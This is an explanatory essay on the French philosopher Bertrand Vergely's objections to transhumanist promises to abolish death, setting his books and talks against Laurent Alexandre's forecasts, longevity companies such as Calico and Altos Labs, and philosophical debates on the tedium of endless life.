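# Bertrand Vergely on death, finitude and the transhumanist promise to end mortality

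## Who is Bertrand Vergely, and what promise to end death does he oppose?

Bertrand Vergely (born 1953) is a French philosopher and Orthodox theologian who writes about death, suffering and faith, mostly for general readers. In *La tentation de l'homme-Dieu* ("The Temptation of the Man-God") he attacks transhumanism, the view that technology can and should take human beings beyond their biological limits, including ageing and, for some, death. The man-God is his name for the human being who refuses every limit and takes himself for God. His quarrel with transhumanists is therefore about finitude, the condition of having limits and above all a limited time to live. Much of it depends on what transhumanists have promised, and their promises vary more than the slogans suggest.

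### A philosopher between Sciences Po and Saint-Serge

Vergely had the standard training of a French academic philosopher. According to Atlantico's author page *Bertrand Vergely*, he graduated from the École normale supérieure and passed the agrégation, the competitive examination for teachers. He then taught khâgne, the class that prepares humanities students for the École normale supérieure's entrance examination. He also teaches at the Institut d'études politiques de Paris (Sciences Po) and at the Institut Saint-Serge, an Orthodox school of theology that Russian émigrés founded in Paris in the 1920s.

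His books are just as mixed. They include a 63-page introduction to Descartes, *Descartes ou l'héroïsme de la modernité* (2008), in a pocket series for beginners. The e-book catalogue Torrossa also lists a 1998 study of Ernst Cassirer's politics and a 2023 philosophical reading of Christ's teaching. Several titles concern death and misfortune, beginning with *La Mort interdite* ("Forbidden Death") in 2001. He also writes for the press, and Atlantico, a news site that describes itself as liberal-conservative, credits him with 274 articles.

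*La tentation de l'homme-Dieu* probably first appeared in 2015. The current paperback, published by Le Passeur on 12 September 2024, is a short essay of 152 small pages. The book covers more than death. In its presentation of the 2024 edition, the publisher describes a single fantasy, the desire to be without limit, and traces it through several parts of modern life. Transhumanism, the publisher writes, "promises to have done with death" and to augment the individual. The publisher asks whether man will be freer as a "perpetual body", a body kept going without end, whether he will be more alive when natural birth and sexual difference have gone, and whether he will be happier in a world of "success for all" and life without risk. The publisher also warns against the "demons" of equality and security, and adds that respecting democracy does not require giving in to them.

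These are the publisher's words, and they show the book's range better than its reasoning. Still, they make it fairly clear that Vergely sees the wish to abolish death as part of a larger refusal of limits, and that the book is not a discussion of cell biology.

He returned to the larger refusal in a 2018 book on the destruction of reality, and again in January 2023, when he spoke at a conference of Alliance VITA, a French association that campaigns against abortion and euthanasia. Alliance VITA's report of the talk (2023) quotes him as saying that modern individualism passes over "the four limits which protect us", which he listed as the differences between man and machine, man and animal, man and woman, and the virtual and the real. Mortality is not on the list, but his view that limits protect the people who have them may matter more than which limits he named. He also complained that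 people now call real whatever they declare and want. He nevertheless ended the talk with hope, because he said unexpected and beneficial events will always occur in reality.

### What transhumanists want

Definitions of transhumanism vary with the sympathies of whoever is defining it. The French philosopher and mathematician Olivier Rey, a critic of the movement, gives a useful one in Institut Diderot's *L'avenir du transhumanisme* (2020), dividing it into an intellectual and a practical side. Intellectually, transhumanists hold that new technologies can fundamentally improve the human condition and that this is highly desirable. In practice, they study and promote technologies that would bring about this improvement, and they try to steer public policy and research money towards it. One can accept a fair amount of the research without accepting the movement's view of what is good.

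The transhumanist movement's own manifesto is milder in tone than its critics. The signatories of the 2002 Transhumanist Declaration claim that people who wish to use technology to extend their physical, mental and reproductive capacities have a moral right to do so. They want to flourish by "transcending our current biological limits". The quoted passage, which appears in de Lorgeril's *L'homme du futur* (2019), published in a Catholic review, obliges nobody to take part and does not mention death. De Lorgeril, who opposes transhumanism, admits that this is a difficulty for his side, because it is hard to see who in a liberal society would object to a right that only volunteers exercise. He answers that the objection has to rest on a conception of what a human being is, since warnings about dangerous side effects only invite the reply that society should manage them.

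Death comes into the discussion because it is the biological limit that people mind most. Calheiros (2019), in *Aspirations métaphysiques et attentes eschatologiques chez les transhumanistes*, describes how philosophers had treated mortality as part of being human, whereas the new technologies come with a promise to turn it into a historical contingency, something true of people only up to a certain date, as smallpox was. Once death looks like a contingency, it becomes harder to bear, because somebody might have prevented it.

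### Three promises in one slogan

French journalists and essayists have a phrase for all this, *tuer la mort*, "to kill death". It covers at least three different promises.

The most modest aim is to cure the diseases of old age, such as cancer, heart failure and dementia. More people would then reach ninety in good health, but they would keep ageing, and their risk of dying in any given year would keep rising. In adults, that risk doubles roughly every eight years. A person cured of one disease would still face the others a little later.

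Stopping ageing is a far bigger undertaking, because it means preventing the risk of death from rising with age at all. The result would be an ageless life, though accident, violence and disease could still end it. Suppose medicine froze everyone's risk of death at one in a thousand per year, about the risk for adults in their thirties in a rich country. The chance of surviving another *n* years would then be 0.999 to the power *n*. Half the population would be dead after about 693 years, some 37 per cent would live another thousand years, and about one person in 22,000 would live another ten thousand. Everyone would still die eventually, and nobody could guess even roughly when their own death would come.

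Literal immortality is a life that cannot end. Repairing cells cannot achieve this, because a fall from a cliff could still kill someone no matter how well their cells were repaired. When pressed, promoters of longevity companies tend to concede that they mean a life of indefinite length, which an accident could cut short.

The phrase "perpetual body" sounds like literal immortality, but the most any laboratory could deliver is an ageless life, and most laboratories are working on diseases. Defenders of life extension, the lengthening of human life by slowing, stopping or reversing ageing, can reasonably say that an argument against an endless body does not yet apply to their position. Whether Vergely's objections to endless life also apply to a very long one is a question for later.

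### Laurent Alexandre and the death of death

The best-known spokesman in France for the promise to end death has been Laurent Alexandre, a urological surgeon who founded the medical website Doctissimo, sold it, and then ran a genome-sequencing company. JC Lattès published his book *La mort de la mort* ("The Death of Death") in 2011, ten years after it published Vergely's *La Mort interdite*.

Alexandre bases his case on what he calls NBIC, the convergence of nanotechnology, biology, computing and cognitive science. He explained how it works in an interview, from 2013 or later, with Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors. Computers analyze genomes and medical data in quantities no physician could handle, while engineers supply brain implants, artificial retinas, whole organs regenerated from tissue, and electronic interfaces inside the cell. In his view, doctors foresaw none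 of this. They were trained to prevent early deaths, not to extend the normal length of life, and he predicted that within fifteen or twenty years they would be signing prescriptions written by machines.

Alexandre predicted that people would gain a few decades of life by 2050, that living to 200 would "soon" be commonplace, and that some people now alive might reach a thousand. As evidence, he cited the statistic that someone who grows a year older comes only nine months closer to death, because life expectancy rises by three months in the meantime.

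The statistic does not support the forecast. If a forty-year-old has forty years left and each passing year uses up only nine months of them, those years last a little over fifty-three, and the person dies at about ninety-three. For the person to escape death, life expectancy would have to rise by a full year every year, four times the rate Alexandre cited. Even his nearest date does not fit the old trend, because gaining three months a year from the mid-2010s would add about nine years by 2050, not a few decades. The trend has also weakened since then, with French women's life expectancy at birth rising only from about 85.4 years in 2014 to 85.6 in 2024. The forecast therefore depends on new technologies speeding up the gains. They may do so, but the past trend does not support that assumption.

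Alexandre's attitude to the movement is odder than his reputation suggests. In the same interview he distanced himself from transhumanist doctrine and called the technology companies "barbarians" who would seize power over medicine, yet he kept his forecast unchanged. In a debate with Rey on the radio station France Culture in December 2017, which de Lorgeril reports, he similarly asked for a middle way between the "psychopathic and megalomaniac" vision of the big American firms and that of the religions, which teach people to accept their lot and death. De Lorgeril says Alexandre presents himself as the pragmatic teacher of a transhumanism he thinks inevitable, and that description seems fair. This position is comfortable to argue from, because he need not defend what he believes will happen anyway, and anyone who objects looks merely resigned.

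Other critics have attacked Alexandre by name. In the radio debate, Rey reproached him for defining the brain more than once as a computer made of meat, and Alexandre played the remark down without denying it. The biologist Jacques Testart, a pioneer of in vitro fertilisation in France, debated Alexandre the following year. According to Gènéthique's *Jacques Testart vs Laurent Alexandre* (2018), Testart called transhumanism an "infantile ideology" that dresses up archaic myths of an immortal and invincible human being. He thought most of its promises were vain but expected them to affect society anyway.

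Artificial intelligence has moved to the centre of Alexandre's case since then. His 2011 argument already relied on AI to read the data, and by 2017 he thought the great issue of the future was how many people could remain compatible with it. A contributor listed on European Scientist's *Tous les articles sur Transhumanisme* remarks that in 2011 Alexandre had no idea AI would arrive so fast. The surprise made him bolder, and in 2024 he published *ChatGPT va nous rendre immortels* ("ChatGPT Will Make Us Immortal"). In 2025 he and the essayist Olivier Babeau published another book, in which they told young people to rethink long university studies because of AI.

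### The companies and the slogan

Alexandre cited as proof Calico, short for California Life Company, which Google created in 2013. He told Le Quotidien du Médecin that its project was "quite officially" called "Kill death". Metzinger (2017), *Silicon Valley is selling an ancient dream of immortality*, gives a more modest stated aim, which was to use advanced technologies to let people "lead longer" lives. The headline shows that even a careful critic like Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher of mind, can readily interpret a promise of longevity as one of immortality. His interpretation had some basis, because Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who wrote in 1999 that humanity would be able "to change the nature of mortality", was by then an executive at Google.

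Calico's work with patients looks like ordinary drug development. In 2014 it and the pharmaceutical company AbbVie agreed to invest up to a combined 1.5 billion dollars. One of the drugs they took into human trials, fosigotifator, was for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. In January 2025 the first results showed that it had not slowed the disease. Success would have been very good news for patients, but it would have taught researchers little about ageing.

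Later ventures have had more money or bolder targets. Altos Labs started in 2022 with three billion dollars and the aim of reversing disease, injury and disability by restoring the health and resilience of cells. Retro Biosciences, which began with 180 million dollars from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, aims to add ten healthy years to human life. Its first drug prepared for human trials is a pill for Alzheimer's disease. Adding ten years would be a lot for medicine to achieve, but it is only about a hundredth of what Alexandre offered the luckiest of his readers.

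| Who | Stated aim or forecast | Promise it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Calico | Longer lives | Curing the diseases of old age, perhaps slowing ageing |
| Altos Labs | Healthier cells, to reverse disease and injury | Curing disease, perhaps reversing ageing |
| Retro Biosciences | Ten more healthy years | Slowing ageing |
| Laurent Alexandre | 200 years for most, 1,000 for some | Stopping ageing |

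Nobody in the table offers literal immortality, but it caught on as a slogan. In January 2018 Deprez (2018), in *Humain, transhumain*, opened a book review by remarking that everybody now knew Google wanted to kill death. *Transhumanisme*, a sceptical article in CNRS Le Journal, the magazine of France's national research centre, gives the movement's final goal as the fusion of man and computer, once man is out of reach of ageing and death. One of its subheadings reports that healthy immortality no longer sells.

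### Whom Vergely is answering

Vergely is best read as answering a kind of claim that Alexandre makes and that the French public came to associate with Google. There is little evidence that he was opposing Alexandre in particular. The publisher's presentation of Vergely's essay names no person or company. The Zermatt Summit Foundation's profile, *Bertrand Vergely*, calls the book a caution against the Promethean side of "certain advocates of new technologies" without naming them. Alliance VITA's account of his 2023 talk mentions neither Alexandre nor Google, although a former manager from the technology industry had spoken just before him.

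This makes it unclear which of the three promises he is disputing. A critic who names his opponent has to quote him, and the quotation shows which promise is meant. A polemic about the perpetual body applies reasonably well to *La mort de la mort* and its thousand-year lives, but it may seem irrelevant to a researcher testing a pill for Alzheimer's disease.

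## What had Vergely already written about death, suffering and wonder?

Vergely had been publishing on misfortune for almost two decades before he attacked the promise to abolish death. In those years he argued against believers who made excuses for pain and atheists who had accepted death. That work was an odd preparation for arguing with people who want nobody to die, and it explains some of the later essay's strengths and at least one of its gaps.

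### Suffering without a justification

Vergely's *La souffrance* (1997) is subtitled "search for lost meaning". In the summary of the 2011 printing, the publisher presents Vergely as looking for a way past two attitudes to suffering. In the past, according to the publisher, people who wanted to save the meaning of life rationalised and justified suffering. Today, people who do not want to condone what makes others suffer deny that existence has any meaning. The publisher calls the old attitude a lie and the modern one despair. Vergely's formula is that life, not suffering, gives meaning "to life and possibly to suffering".

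The word "possibly" matters in Vergely's formula because it allows that some suffering has no meaning. On his account, suffering has only the meaning it gets from the life around it. If it had a meaning in itself, every case would have one, including a small child's bone cancer, and pain would be good at least as a means to something. A woman who nursed her dying husband may later count those months as part of a marriage she is glad to have had, without thinking that the cancer did either of them any good.

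In Vergely's formula, the meaning of a life that contains suffering comes from life rather than from the sufferer. *Le sens dévoilement ou dévoiement*, a review in Le Quotidien du Médecin, reports that in a later book, *Notre vie a un sens !* ("Our Life Has a Meaning!"), he asks whether life has meaning merely because someone gives meaning to his own. According to the reviewer, Vergely looks for meaning in a "life behind life", which philosophers have variously called Being, Substance, First Cause or God. So he seems to think that people discover meaning rather than create it.

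The reviewer suspects Vergely of circular reasoning, like the doctors who explained that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". "Life gives meaning to life" does look circular as an explanation. Vergely could defend it as a denial that life needs any justification from outside itself. That reading avoids the circularity, but it loses most of the help the formula might have offered someone in despair.

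The publisher's summary ends with a stronger claim, that because suffering exists, life "must" have all the more meaning. This is a bad inference, since pain is no evidence of meaning. The claim is much better read as a demand on other people, who owe a person in pain more reasons to go on living than they owe anyone else.

### Does he excuse avoidable pain?

Any book that connects suffering with meaning is open to the practical objection that it can make pain easier to tolerate, especially other people's pain, even if its author never calls pain good. A nurse who believes that pain teaches patience may be slow to give morphine, and a government minister who believes that hardship builds character may spend less on preventing it.

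Vergely anticipated the cruder form of this complaint. According to its table of contents, *La souffrance* devotes one part to how meaning itself makes people suffer, with chapters on the errors of "the pedagogy of pain" and "the hells of salvation through suffering". The second is a striking thing for a Christian author to condemn. The next part is about the suffering that comes from denying meaning, and includes a chapter on the dead ends of "politicisation". That title could describe an attack on political remedies for suffering or on the idea that politics explains all of it.

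Vergely also discussed suffering in a January 2020 talk at the Institut catholique de Paris. Pierre Emalieu, a member of the Xaverian missionary order, summarised it in Saveriani's *Un tournant anthropologique du rapport au corps et au corps souffrant*. Vergely distinguished suffering from pain, even extreme pain. To suffer, he said, is to be subjected to something, as when pain takes possession of a person and makes him a slave, and the problem of suffering is therefore how to pass from slavery to freedom. This definition helps him against the objection, because someone who describes suffering as slavery can hardly recommend it. A patient whose pain has driven out every other thought is clearly enslaved in this sense, so giving him morphine would count as freeing him.

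Other remarks in the talk are less reassuring. Vergely distinguished relief from healing, which he described as reconciliation with oneself, with others, with the world and with God. He said that a person can hurt and still be in good health, and gave the example of people who are pained by what is done to human beings but are, in his view, very well. This is true of compassion, but much less obviously true of physical pain such as arthritis. He also held that the suffering of waiting can do good, because someone who gives up his impatience enters a deep rest and discovers there that he is a child of God. The good comes from giving up the impatience, so he has not returned to the pedagogy of pain, but it would be useful to know how he would apply this to someone who has waited two years for a hip replacement.

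The French verb *supporter* means both to endure and to hold up, and Vergely used both senses. He took Christ as the model of someone who places himself beneath other people and carries them. Bearing a burden in this way is an action, whereas he defined suffering as something a person undergoes. The distinction is good, but it applies less well to a tumour than to burdens people take up for others.

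Emalieu also reports that Vergely believes all the suffering in the world comes from people's failure to realise that they exist. This is a paraphrase and may compress his view. Taken literally, the claim is false of famine. It also traces suffering to a failing in the sufferers, which is uncomfortably close to the rationalising he rejected in 1997. His own definition makes the claim more plausible, since someone fully aware of existing may not belong entirely to his pain, but "all" is still hard to believe. Vergely does not think pain is good, but the charge that he undervalues plain relief has not really been answered.

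### What makes death forbidden

*La Mort interdite* (2001) is the earlier book closest to Vergely's quarrel with transhumanism. The fullest account of its argument is a review by Jean-Jacques Lavoie, who had reservations, in the Quebec journal Frontières. According to that review, *VERGELY, Bertrand, La mort interdite* (2002), Vergely starts by observing that the modern world is in crisis over death and no longer knows what death or life means. He blames materialism for blunting the otherness that separates death from life.

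Vergely thinks materialists have done this with three ideas. The first is that life is really death, because ageing devours the living from inside. The second, which people may come to believe once they accept the first, is that death is really life. Lavoie describes this as a kind of suicidal euphoria. The third is that life and death are partners in a universe that is forever being reborn. All three ideas are very old, but for Vergely they make up today's wisdom. He concludes that "we live under the dictatorship of the tragic", which deprives death of all mystery.

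Lavoie never explains the word "forbidden" in the title. The French historian Philippe Ariès used the phrase "forbidden death" in the 1970s for the modern habit of moving the dying into hospitals and discouraging visible mourning. Ariès meant death that nobody mentions, whereas the people Vergely criticises constantly theorise about death, flirt with it and make plans for it. But they rule out death as a mystery, something other than life that no theory has explained. This is probably the sense of the title, and if so, the forbidding is done by materialist philosophers and a public that has absorbed their outlook.

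Vergely writes that people with this outlook fear death, are fascinated by it, or mix the two and "float" in front of it until it makes them ill. Some play with it. His example, in the pages Lavoie liked best, is speed, where death is treated as part of a thrill and no longer as the end of life. He then turns to suicide, euthanasia and abortion, arguing particularly with feminists, and Lavoie complains that his questions soon become condemnations. Vergely is criticising the dream of using technical means to die quickly, well and beautifully. The passage helps to explain the title, because it suggests that people can avoid facing death by organising it as well as by keeping quiet about it. It is less convincing about individual patients, because someone with a fatal nerve disease who asks a doctor to end her life has usually thought harder about death than her healthy neighbours have.

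On this account, the living lose both a belief and a practice. The belief is in the soul, which Vergely defends as a reality distinct from the body, drawing on Plato and Christian tradition. He takes the corpse seriously as evidence against him, since the sight of a dead body helps persuade people that nothing is left. This leads him to a long reflection on the Shoah, which he calls the "cadaverisation of the world". The practice is the funeral rite, and he ends by pleading for its return together with Christian salvation. His plea for rites can be accepted without the theology, because mourners who don't believe in a soul still need a day, a place and something to do.

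His accusation against materialism is weaker. Lavoie names André Comte-Sponville and Michel Onfray, two widely read French atheists, as the main targets of the polemic. Either could reply that atheists separate life and death more sharply than anyone, because they think nothing of the person survives, while Vergely, who believes in the soul, makes the two continuous. Vergely could answer that he is protecting the strangeness of death rather than its finality, but then "otherness" was a misleading word. Lavoie's general verdict, that the book is too hurried and lacks unity, seems fair on this point at least.

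In April 2011 the Carrousel du Louvre in Paris held the first *Salon de la mort*, or death fair, for the general public. Atlantico marked the occasion by interviewing Vergely in *La mort ne fait pas mal* ("Death doesn't hurt") (Vergely, 2011). The fair counts somewhat against the theory that death is unmentionable, but it fits Vergely's version of that theory rather well. The idea in the headline is less distinctive, since Epicurus, a materialist, consoled people in much the same way by arguing that the dead feel nothing.

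### Living as the answer to evil

In *Le Silence de Dieu* (Presses de la Renaissance, 2006), Vergely turned his attention from the sufferer to God. The publisher's description of the paperback (Vergely, 2017) opens with the protest of Ivan Karamazov, the Dostoevsky character who asks how God, if he exists, can tolerate the evil on earth. In the novel, Ivan goes further and refuses any final harmony that requires the tears of one tortured child. Vergely considers Ivan's question with the help of writers including Augustine, Voltaire, Nietzsche and the Auschwitz survivor Primo Levi.

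The description quotes his answer: "It is living that is the answer to evil, and not understanding evil." He adds that life is found in life, not in death and crime. This continues the thought of *La souffrance*. Someone who explains why God allows a child's agony has already begun to justify it, and Vergely would rather have no explanation than one that does this.

Vergely's sentence is humane, but it does not answer Ivan, who wanted to know whether a good God could permit such things. A person can live as well as possible without learning anything about that, and the child who died no longer has that option. A defender of life extension could also accept the sentence as it stands.

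### Wonder and the busy adult

*Retour à l'émerveillement* ("Return to Wonder") followed, probably in 2010. For Vergely, wonder is the capacity to be struck by the fact that things and people exist. His friend Raphaël Enthoven, a philosopher and broadcaster, described the book in an interview with La Réserve Magazine, *Raphaël Enthoven*. He said that Vergely evokes childhood, when every discovery is an event, and contrasts it with the adult who is "locked in his emergencies" and has become too busy to wonder.

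Enthoven's one objection is that Vergely does not insist enough that "child" and "adult" are metaphors. For Enthoven, childhood is the ability to look at a familiar thing as if for the first time, and adulthood is the habit of reducing the world to one's need for it. Because these are attitudes, people can recover wonder at any age, and the word "return" in the title suggests that Vergely thinks so too. If the contrast were literal, wonder would fade with the years, and a man of three hundred would have no hope of recovering it. Enthoven is also more cheerful than Vergely and does not believe that the capacity for wonder is under threat, even from screens.

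There is no good evidence that Vergely says wonder depends on knowing that life ends, a question that is important for the later quarrel. Enthoven, speaking for himself in the same interview, does connect the two. He says that to be astonished is at bottom to be astonished at existing, and that death astonishes people every time although nothing is more predictable. But he thinks astonishment leads to an acute sense of mortality, and he does not claim that astonishment requires one.

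Vergely's own closest statement comes from the 2020 talk. According to Saveriani, he invited people to stop and immerse themselves in the "pure fact of existence", which he calls the original gift by which anything exists. Someone who does so feels in communion with the world, with other people and with life. This doesn't depend on how long a life lasts, because existence is just as inexplicable for a woman with a thousand years ahead of her as for a woman with ten.

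The remark about emergencies may even count against finitude, since adults hurry partly because their time is short. A defender of mortality would answer that people with endless time would put off looking at anything. Both claims are guesses about psychology, and Vergely's account of wonder does not favour either.

### What carried over into the essay on the man-God

Vergely held several of the convictions in *La tentation de l'homme-Dieu* before he wrote it. Its publisher asks whether man will be more alive once natural birth has gone, which makes sense only if being alive is more than not being dead. Vergely had assumed this since 1997. In a 2001 book, he defended a soul distinct from the body and attacked the dream of a technical way to die well, whereas the later book concerns the dream of not dying at all.

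The theory of limits seems new, since neither Lavoie nor the publishers of the earlier books trace the wish to escape death to a general refusal of limits. Their accounts don't mention the man-God either. Vergely may have come across the idea in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, where the devil who visits Ivan foretells a "man-god" who will conquer nature by will and science. But Dostoevsky's man-god knows he is mortal and accepts death calmly, while Vergely's refuses it.

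In 2001 Vergely wanted people to stop confusing life with death and to respect the mystery of dying. A transhumanist can agree that death is utterly unlike life, and give that as his reason for wanting to be rid of it. To answer that argument, Vergely needs to show that people are better off for having to die. His earlier books do not show this, and respect for the mystery of dying does not establish it.

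## Would people who no longer aged or died be freer, more alive or happier?

The publisher's presentation of Vergely's *La tentation de l'homme-Dieu* comes closest to a case that people are better off for having to die. The publisher asks whether man would be freer as a "perpetual body", more alive without natural birth and sexual difference, and happier in a life without risk. These questions are left open, but the tone makes clear that Vergely would answer no to all three. His reasons appear mostly in his talks of 2020 and 2023, and they do not always fully support that answer. How well they support it also depends a good deal on which kind of endless life he is rejecting.

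### A thousand years on average

In *L'immortalité et ses impatients*, Dorthe (2015) describes what people have announced as the end of mortality due to biological ageing. If the yearly risk of dying stayed at 1 in 1,000, half of an ageless population would still be dead within about 693 years. The average remaining life would be one divided by the risk, or 1,000 years. This is longer than 693 years because a small number of people would live for several thousand years.

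The assumed risk of death, 1 in 1,000 a year, is slightly pessimistic for young adults in France. In the mortality tables of INSEE, the national statistics office, men in their late twenties die at a rate of roughly 0.6 per 1,000 a year, and women at less than 0.3. If those rates stayed constant, the men would live nearly 1,700 more years on average and the women more than 3,000. A rate of 1 in 1,000 is closer to that of Frenchmen in their late thirties. Americans aged 25 to 34 had a higher rate, about 1.5 per 1,000 in 2023, which would give them fewer than 700 more years on average.

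If the risk of dying stays at one in a thousand each year, remaining life expectancy never shrinks. A woman who had already lived 800 years could expect another 1,000, just as she could at the start. So ageless people would still be finite, and would lose only the rough idea people now have of when they will die. If Vergely's complaint is that transhumanists want to be without limit, it fits poorly with ageless people, who would still have to guard against fatal accidents.

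### Would a perpetual body make anyone freer?

Two sources together supply something like Vergely's answer. In his 2020 talk he described suffering as slavery, the state of a person whom something else has taken over. The publisher of the essay describes the man-God as a being "drunk" on the reign of the unlimited. Combined, they give this:

1. A person whom something else possesses is a slave to it.
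2. The desire to be without limit possesses the person who wants a perpetual body.
3. So giving him a perpetual body would not make him free.

This argument is a reconstruction, and its first premise comes from a discussion of pain. It is still a respectable argument, and the Stoics said similar things about people who cannot bear to lose what they have. Its weakness is the second premise, which describes people's state of mind rather than their bodies. Some people who want to stop ageing are no doubt obsessed, but others would take the treatment as they take a tetanus injection and think no more about it, and the argument gives no reason to call them slaves.

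A defender of life extension can also reply that mortality itself limits freedom. The essayist Nicholas, in *Immortalité*, argues that the constant fact of death makes all talk of freedom ultimately futile. Secular people in the West have lost the hope of supernatural survival, he thinks, and brave theories of freedom that passively accept personal extinction now sound hollow to them. This goes too far, because a prisoner released after twenty years has gained his freedom even though he will die. If only the deathless were free, ageless people, who could still die, would not be free either. Vergely would find it harder to dismiss the more modest claim that ageing closes off choices. A man of seventy-five who wishes he had become a surgeon cannot become one, but he could if he had two centuries of good health ahead of him.

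But one person's extra years can deprive other people of their liberty. Franco governed Spain until he died in 1975, at eighty-two, and Spaniards did not have to overthrow him. An ageless dictator with the risks assumed above would have an even chance of lasting almost seven centuries, unless somebody removed him. Ageless newspaper owners and holders of university chairs would pose the same problem, though less severely. This seems a better argument against ageless life than the one about possession, because it doesn't depend on what anybody feels. The obvious reply is that term limits would do less harm than having everyone die, although dictators tend not to respect them.

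Literal immortality raises a worse problem. The Institut catholique de Paris' *Transhumanisme et immortalité*, which presents work by Christine Leroy, uses the example of Tantalus, whom the Greek gods condemned to permanent hunger and thirst. If a victim cannot die, a sadist can torment him forever. This is a nearly decisive objection to a life that cannot end, but nobody can offer such a life. An ageless prisoner could still die, so his torment would end, but it might last for centuries first. The objection therefore still has some force against a life without ageing.

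### Birth, sex and being more alive

Vergely's second answer starts from a premise he had held since the 1990s, that being alive is more than not being dead. In 2023 he added that the difference between man and woman is one of the limits that protect people. He can then argue that if transhumanists do away with that difference and with natural birth, their perpetual bodies would last longer without being any more alive. This follows only if birth and sexual difference help make people alive in his fuller sense, which his claim about protection does not show.

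Vergely's second line of thought may serve him better. In *Notre vie a un sens !*, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, he disputes Rimbaud's sentence "true life is absent". On this view, full life is already here, and someone who waits for technology before starting to live makes Rimbaud's mistake. This is good advice, but a person can be convinced that true life is present and want more of it for exactly that reason.

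Stopping ageing would abolish neither birth nor the sexes, which is the strongest reply to the question as the publisher phrases it. A woman who took a drug that kept her tissues as they were at thirty would still be a woman, and if the drug also preserved her ovaries, she could have a child at two hundred. Artificial wombs and the redesign of sex are separate projects from stopping ageing, and a person can want any one of the three without the others. Vergely treats them as one project because he sees a single desire behind them. Perhaps there is such a desire, but a shared motive does not mean the projects must be accepted or rejected together.

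Births would become rare, however, and the arithmetic supports Vergely's case better than his own premises do. If 1 person in 1,000 died each year, a population would stay level only with 1 birth per 1,000 people. France now has nearly 10. At the lower rate, its 68 million people would have about 68,000 births a year instead of some 660,000, and in the long run fewer than 2 per cent of the population would be under eighteen, compared with about a fifth today. If the French kept having children at the present rate, the population would double roughly every eighty years.

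The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that whoever abolishes death must abolish procreation too, and that humanity would then lose the people who see the world for the first time. This is very close to Vergely's subject of wonder, and it is odd that the presentation of his essay mentions natural birth without making the connection. The argument applies almost as strongly to ageless life. A defender can answer that nobody wrongs a child by not conceiving it, while an old man who dies does lose something. This seems right about individuals, but it does not show that a society with so few children would be livelier.

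### A life without risk

On happiness the publisher gives slightly more to work with, because the question ties a life without risk to "success for all" and the presentation warns against the "demons" of security. In 2023 Vergely also said that unexpected and beneficial events will always occur in reality. One can get an argument out of this:

1. Much of what makes people happy comes to them unexpectedly.
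2. People who try to remove all risk from their lives also shut out the unexpected.
3. So they will not be happier.

Both premises are plausible, and the American entrepreneur Bryan Johnson illustrates the second. In *La vie de Bryan 2.0*, Huneman (2026) describes how Johnson devotes every hour of his life to avoiding death, until a rare disease undoes years of his protocols. Huneman compares him with Raphaël de Valentin, the hero of Balzac's *La Peau de chagrin*, who owns a magic skin that grants his wishes but shrinks each time, taking some of his life with it. Raphaël ends up avoiding desire altogether and, in the sentence Huneman quotes, wanted so much to live that he "no longer lived".

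But Johnson follows much of his regime because he still ages. Someone who could take an effective treatment twice a year wouldn't need to spend the hours it takes. Ageing also makes people more careful. A fall that would only bruise a boy can put his grandmother in hospital for a month, so she stops climbing ladders and then stairs.

Vergely's worry that ageless people would be more cautious, having more to lose, is reasonable if they would count the years of life they were risking. Suppose that a day's climbing carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. The expected loss is a little over four hours of life for someone with fifty years left, and between three and four days for someone with a thousand. An ageless climber who counts in years therefore has more reason to stay at home than her mortal ancestor had. But if she counts in shares of her remaining life, the expected loss is one part in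 100,000 for both of them, and the arithmetic doesn't show which way people would count.

Vergely may also be right that the pursuit of immortality has a competitive side. Chiodo (2026), in *Technology defeating death*, observes that more and more millionaires fund research on extreme longevity as if beating death were the highest success a highly successful person could achieve. People who think of death this way will presumably experience it as a failure. That gives them reason to think about it differently, but it hardly justifies stopping the research.

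### Do limits give life meaning?

Many critics of transhumanism believe that people's lives have meaning because they are limited, and this belief underlies all three questions. The Viennese psychiatrist Viktor Frankl argued in *The Doctor and the Soul* that immortal people could justifiably put off every action forever, and it would never matter whether they did something now.

Frankl is right that deadlines focus the mind, but death is not the only deadline. A daughter is six for only one year, however long her father can expect to live. Friends move away, and quarrels become harder to mend. People who didn't age would also still die, though on no fixed date. A man who put off reconciling with his brother for three centuries would have about a one in four chance of dying before he did it, and his brother would face the same risk. Frankl's argument therefore counts only against literal immortality,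 and even then less strongly than he thought.

Some patients with a fatal diagnosis say that their last months mean more to them than the years before, but very few would refuse a cure for that reason. Learning that they have little time left can evidently make people notice what they value, though they seem to have valued it already.

Vergely's earlier work makes it hard for him to argue that death gives life meaning. In 1997 he argued that life, not suffering, gives meaning to life. By the same reasoning, life should not need death to give it meaning, and in *Le Silence de Dieu* he wrote that life is found in life and not in death. In 2023 he made the different and more careful claim that limits protect people, but he then has to explain what mortality protects them from. Entrenched rulers and a childless world would be good answers, and perhaps boredom would be too.

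### Tedium, and the woman of 342

The objection that endless life would be boring usually appears as a joke. *Transhumanisme un cauchemar annoncé*, a review in Le Quotidien du médecin of a book against transhumanism, borrows Woody Allen's line that eternity may be dull, especially towards the end. The English philosopher Bernard Williams made the objection a serious argument in "The Makropulos Case" (1973). He took his example from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whose father, a court physician, gave her an elixir of life. She is 342 and stopped aging at 42. She has become indifferent to everything, and in the end she refuses another dose and dies.

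Williams did not think that death is good. He distinguished desires that a person has only on the condition that she is alive, such as wanting a warm room, from what he called categorical desires, which give her a reason to be alive. A mother who wants to see her son grow up has a categorical desire, and death would be a misfortune for her because it would frustrate that desire. Williams then asked what would give someone reason to want an endless life. She must be the one who lives it, and her future state must connect suitably with the aims she has now. If her character stays fixed, everything that could happen to a person of that character and make sense to her will eventually have happened, so her categorical desires will run out and her life will become tedious. If her character changes enough to prevent this, the later person's satisfactions will no longer fulfil anything the earlier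 one wanted, and the life will no longer be her own.

The American philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994). He conceded that some pleasures can be used up. A man who climbs a mountain only to prove that he has overcome his fear of heights has no reason to climb it again. But Fischer argued that other pleasures, such as sex, good food, music and prayer, can be enjoyed repeatedly if a person spaces them out sensibly. As for the other half of the dilemma, people's characters already change a great deal in eighty years. A student of twenty does not usually see her seventy-year-old self as a stranger whose happiness doesn't matter to her, so long as the changes happen gradually and for reasons she could respect.

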